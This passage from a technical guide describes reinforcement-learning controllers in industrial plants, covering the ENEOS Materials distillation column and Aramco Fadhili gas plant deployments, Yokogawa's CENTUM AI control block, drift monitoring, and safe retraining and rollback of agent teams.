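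Engineers also have to measure the saving on the real plant. Alternating the agents and the old control week by week is fairer than the before-and-after comparison at the Cherepovets steel mill, but small savings take a long time to confirm. If steam use varies by 8% from week to week, engineers need about 40 weeks under each controller for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving. Correcting for feed and weather might reduce the variation to 3%, and six weeks under each would then be enough.

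### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented deployment is on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when it became part of ENEOS Materials. Most public information about the deployment comes from the owner and from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. The controller uses FKDPP, the algorithm described in the section on dividing the plant.

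Yokogawa approached JSR in 2020 for a plant on which to demonstrate the algorithm, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. JSR's engineers already had a problem for it. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura says the company looked for a process that needed frequent operator action, had useful data, and offered a worthwhile gain in stability, quality and energy use. He says it did not want to replace PID or advanced process control (the industry's term for MPC and similar methods) where they worked well.

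The column met those conditions. Operators had to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes and had to allow for changes in the weather. The plant had already tried and failed to automate the valves with its DCS and with advanced process control.

The project started in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column, trained the controller in it, and reviewed the result with the plant's engineers. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy saving was unclear, they went back to training. For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the accepted valve settings into the DCS. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they had about 17,500 chances to compare the recommendations with their own judgment. They were already making adjustments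 at that pace, so reviewing the recommendations added little work.

Closed-loop operation began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days, or 840 hours. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to normal DCS control at any time. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned. Sakura said there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. But one of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

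After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. The controller had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year. Staff say it keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to reach 2%. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model.

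The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the associated CO₂ emissions. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the comparison covers only the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not cover the column's whole energy use. The baseline is manual control, and the companies do not describe how they corrected for feed and weather. A saving of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but a comparison with manual control does not show how much a better conventional controller would have saved.

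By the test-size calculation, 35 days without a failure support a failure rate below about 8% per day. The longer record of more than four years, about 1,500 days, would support a rate below 1 in 500 per day if every day had been free of failures and the controller had stayed the same, but the controller changed at least once.

This case covers one column with two valves, rather than a team of agents across a plant. FKDPP can give each valve its own agent, but the companies describe one control model for both. The case is strong evidence that a learned controller can run a real unit for years with ordinary protections in place, but it provides little evidence about agents on separate units that disturb one another through a recycle.

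### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is closer to that situation. Yokogawa (2025) announced on 29 October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas. Steam then drives those gases out of the solution, and pumps return it to absorb more. The returning solution connects the steam step to the absorption step, much as the recycle connects the separator to the reactors in the example plant.

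Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing CENTUM control system so that its safety functions still applied. The agents went into service in three phases, each covering more sections, until they controlled the core of the process. Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* adds that the agents were meant for areas that had been hard to automate and needed manual operation.

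Yokogawa's first reported results were 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, a more stable process and significantly fewer manual interventions. Both companies describe these figures as initial. Control Global repeated them in spring 2026, when the detailed evaluation was still unfinished. Circulating less amine would by itself reduce both the steam needed to regenerate the solution and the power needed to pump it, so the three savings may have one cause. The electricity saving is small enough that confirming it would need a careful comparison, and the companies have not described one.

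Yokogawa's president said that the results had exceeded expectations, without giving the expectations. The companies have also not published:

- the number of agents, and which valves or set-points each one controls;
- the training time, the number of seeds and the accuracy of the simulator;
- the length of each phase, and the condition for starting the next;
- the period and the baseline behind the savings;
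- the number of operator interventions before and after;
- the performance of each agent, or of the team with one agent switched off.

The announcement is therefore good evidence that a team of agents can control connected sections of a working gas plant, but weak evidence about the size of the benefit. It gives no way to judge whether several agents were better than one.

### Learned control as a standard DCS function

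Yokogawa has since made this kind of control part of its ordinary product. Release R7.02 of its CENTUM control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, reports that an "AI control block" runs in the same field controller as the PID loops and calculates commands from a model trained with FKDPP. Operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The summary also describes a second function that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributed.

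Plants previously needed extra equipment to run the model. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate computer that exchanged data with the DCS through a standard industrial protocol. Moving the model into the field controller removes a link that could fail. It also puts the agent, its fallback PID loop and possibly its safety filter on the same hardware, where one fault could disable all three. A safety filter on that hardware may fail IEC 61511's independence condition and receive no credit in the hazard analysis.

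A standard function makes learned control easier to install, but it does not show that the control is safe on a particular plant. Le Fil IA reports that the user evaluates the model before start-up, so the test scenarios remain the owner's responsibility. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describe how Yokogawa's service prepares a model. The customer supplies two years of process history, software builds a simulator from it, FKDPP trains in the simulator, and the customer receives the model with a performance report. Donepudi and colleagues also report that FKDPP reached stable control of simulated distillation and similar processes within about 30 learning iterations, but they do not give the training time in hours.

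A simulator trained only on data from two years of normal operation may be wrong in the conditions that the fault tests cover. The owner should therefore run those tests on a model that includes the plant's physics, such as an operator-training simulator.

Le Fil IA reports that an EU law adopted on 8 July 2026 confirmed the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under the same law, a system that only optimises, automates or controls quality is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Whether a controller that moves valves is high-risk therefore depends on each site's hazard analysis.

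### Drift

After commissioning, the plant gradually becomes less like the simulated one as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age, sensors lose accuracy and maintenance crews replace valves. This is called *drift*, and it can make a policy that was good in the first month mediocre or unsafe even if its software hasn't changed.

The evidence on how long a policy lasts is thin and partly contradictory. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after modifications during the ENEOS Materials shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues write that it resumed without retraining. Yokogawa later reported that a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The engineers may have chosen to improve a model that would still have worked, but the case does not establish that one unchanged policy ran for four years.

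A team of agents can hide drift in the plant by compensating for it. For example, if fouling cuts the heat from the separator's jacket by a tenth, the recycle cools and the reactors' agent adds heat to make up for it. Product purity and the team's reward hardly change, but the reactors' heaters are now closer to full power. Engineers should therefore monitor each agent as well as the team.

| What to log for each agent | What an increase may mean |
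|---|---|
| Share of commands that the safety filter changes | The unit is running closer to a limit, or in conditions that training did not cover |
| Share of time at the edge of the permitted range | The equipment has weakened, or the bounds are too tight |
| Operator takeovers, with reasons | Operators have seen a problem that the measurements do not show |
| Gap between the simulator's prediction and the measured response | The unit no longer behaves like its model |

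Prediction error usually gives the earliest warning because it can rise before the agent performs badly. For example, engineers could predict the separator's temperature five minutes ahead and average the error over each day. If this daily average normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 K, and fouling adds an error of 0.1 K a week, an alarm set at three standard deviations (0.9 K) goes off after about nine weeks. Averaging over seven days reduces the standard deviation to 0.11 K if the daily errors are independent, and an alarm at three standard deviations then goes off after about four weeks.

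When the alarm sounds, operators should first check whether the plant needs maintenance. Cleaning the jacket restores the conditions that the agents trained for, whereas retraining adapts them to a fault that operators may soon repair. Retraining makes sense for lasting changes, such as a new catalyst or a larger valve.

The agents should not keep learning in service, because the policy controlling the plant would then no longer be the one that passed the tests. Donepudi and colleagues compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but in the process they describe, training happens in the simulator before delivery.

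### Retraining one agent

If only the separator has changed, retraining only its agent takes less computation than retraining them all. However, this changes the environment of the reactors' agent, which was trained to work with the old separator agent.

Retraining one agent can make the plant unstable, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the separator's agent changes its temperature by 0.8 K for every 1 K change in the reactors, and the reactors' agent changes theirs by 0.9 K for every 1 K change in the separator. A disturbance that travels once around the plant returns at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its original size, so it dies out. If retraining raises the separator agent's response from 0.8 K to 1.2 K, the disturbance returns at 1.08 times its original size and more than doubles after ten trips.

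Testing the new agent with the reactors held at fixed temperatures would miss the oscillation, because the reactors would not send the disturbance back. Training it against the reactors' agent, with that agent's policy frozen, should expose the oscillation in normal operation. This training would still leave out faults, such as a lost message or a stuck valve, in which the two agents also affect each other. The safety margins may also need checking if the filter's limits were based on the old agent's largest move.

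The whole team therefore has to repeat the simulator tests, including every fault. On 32 copies of the simulator, 3,000 runs of each of the five faults take 11 hours, less than the 26 hours needed to train five new seeds. The later stages take more calendar time, but engineers can shorten them when the change is small. After a small retuning, the new agent could run in shadow mode beside the one in service for a few weeks, while engineers examine the moments when the two differ most. After a change of catalyst, a new period in advisory mode is easier to justify.

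ENEOS Materials keeps its current model available while it develops a new one, so that the plant can switch back if the new one performs poorly. For a team of agents, the equivalent is to store them all as one numbered set, together with the filter settings and the tuning of the loops below them. Switching back only the separator's agent would pair it with the current version of the reactors' agent, a combination that may be untested.
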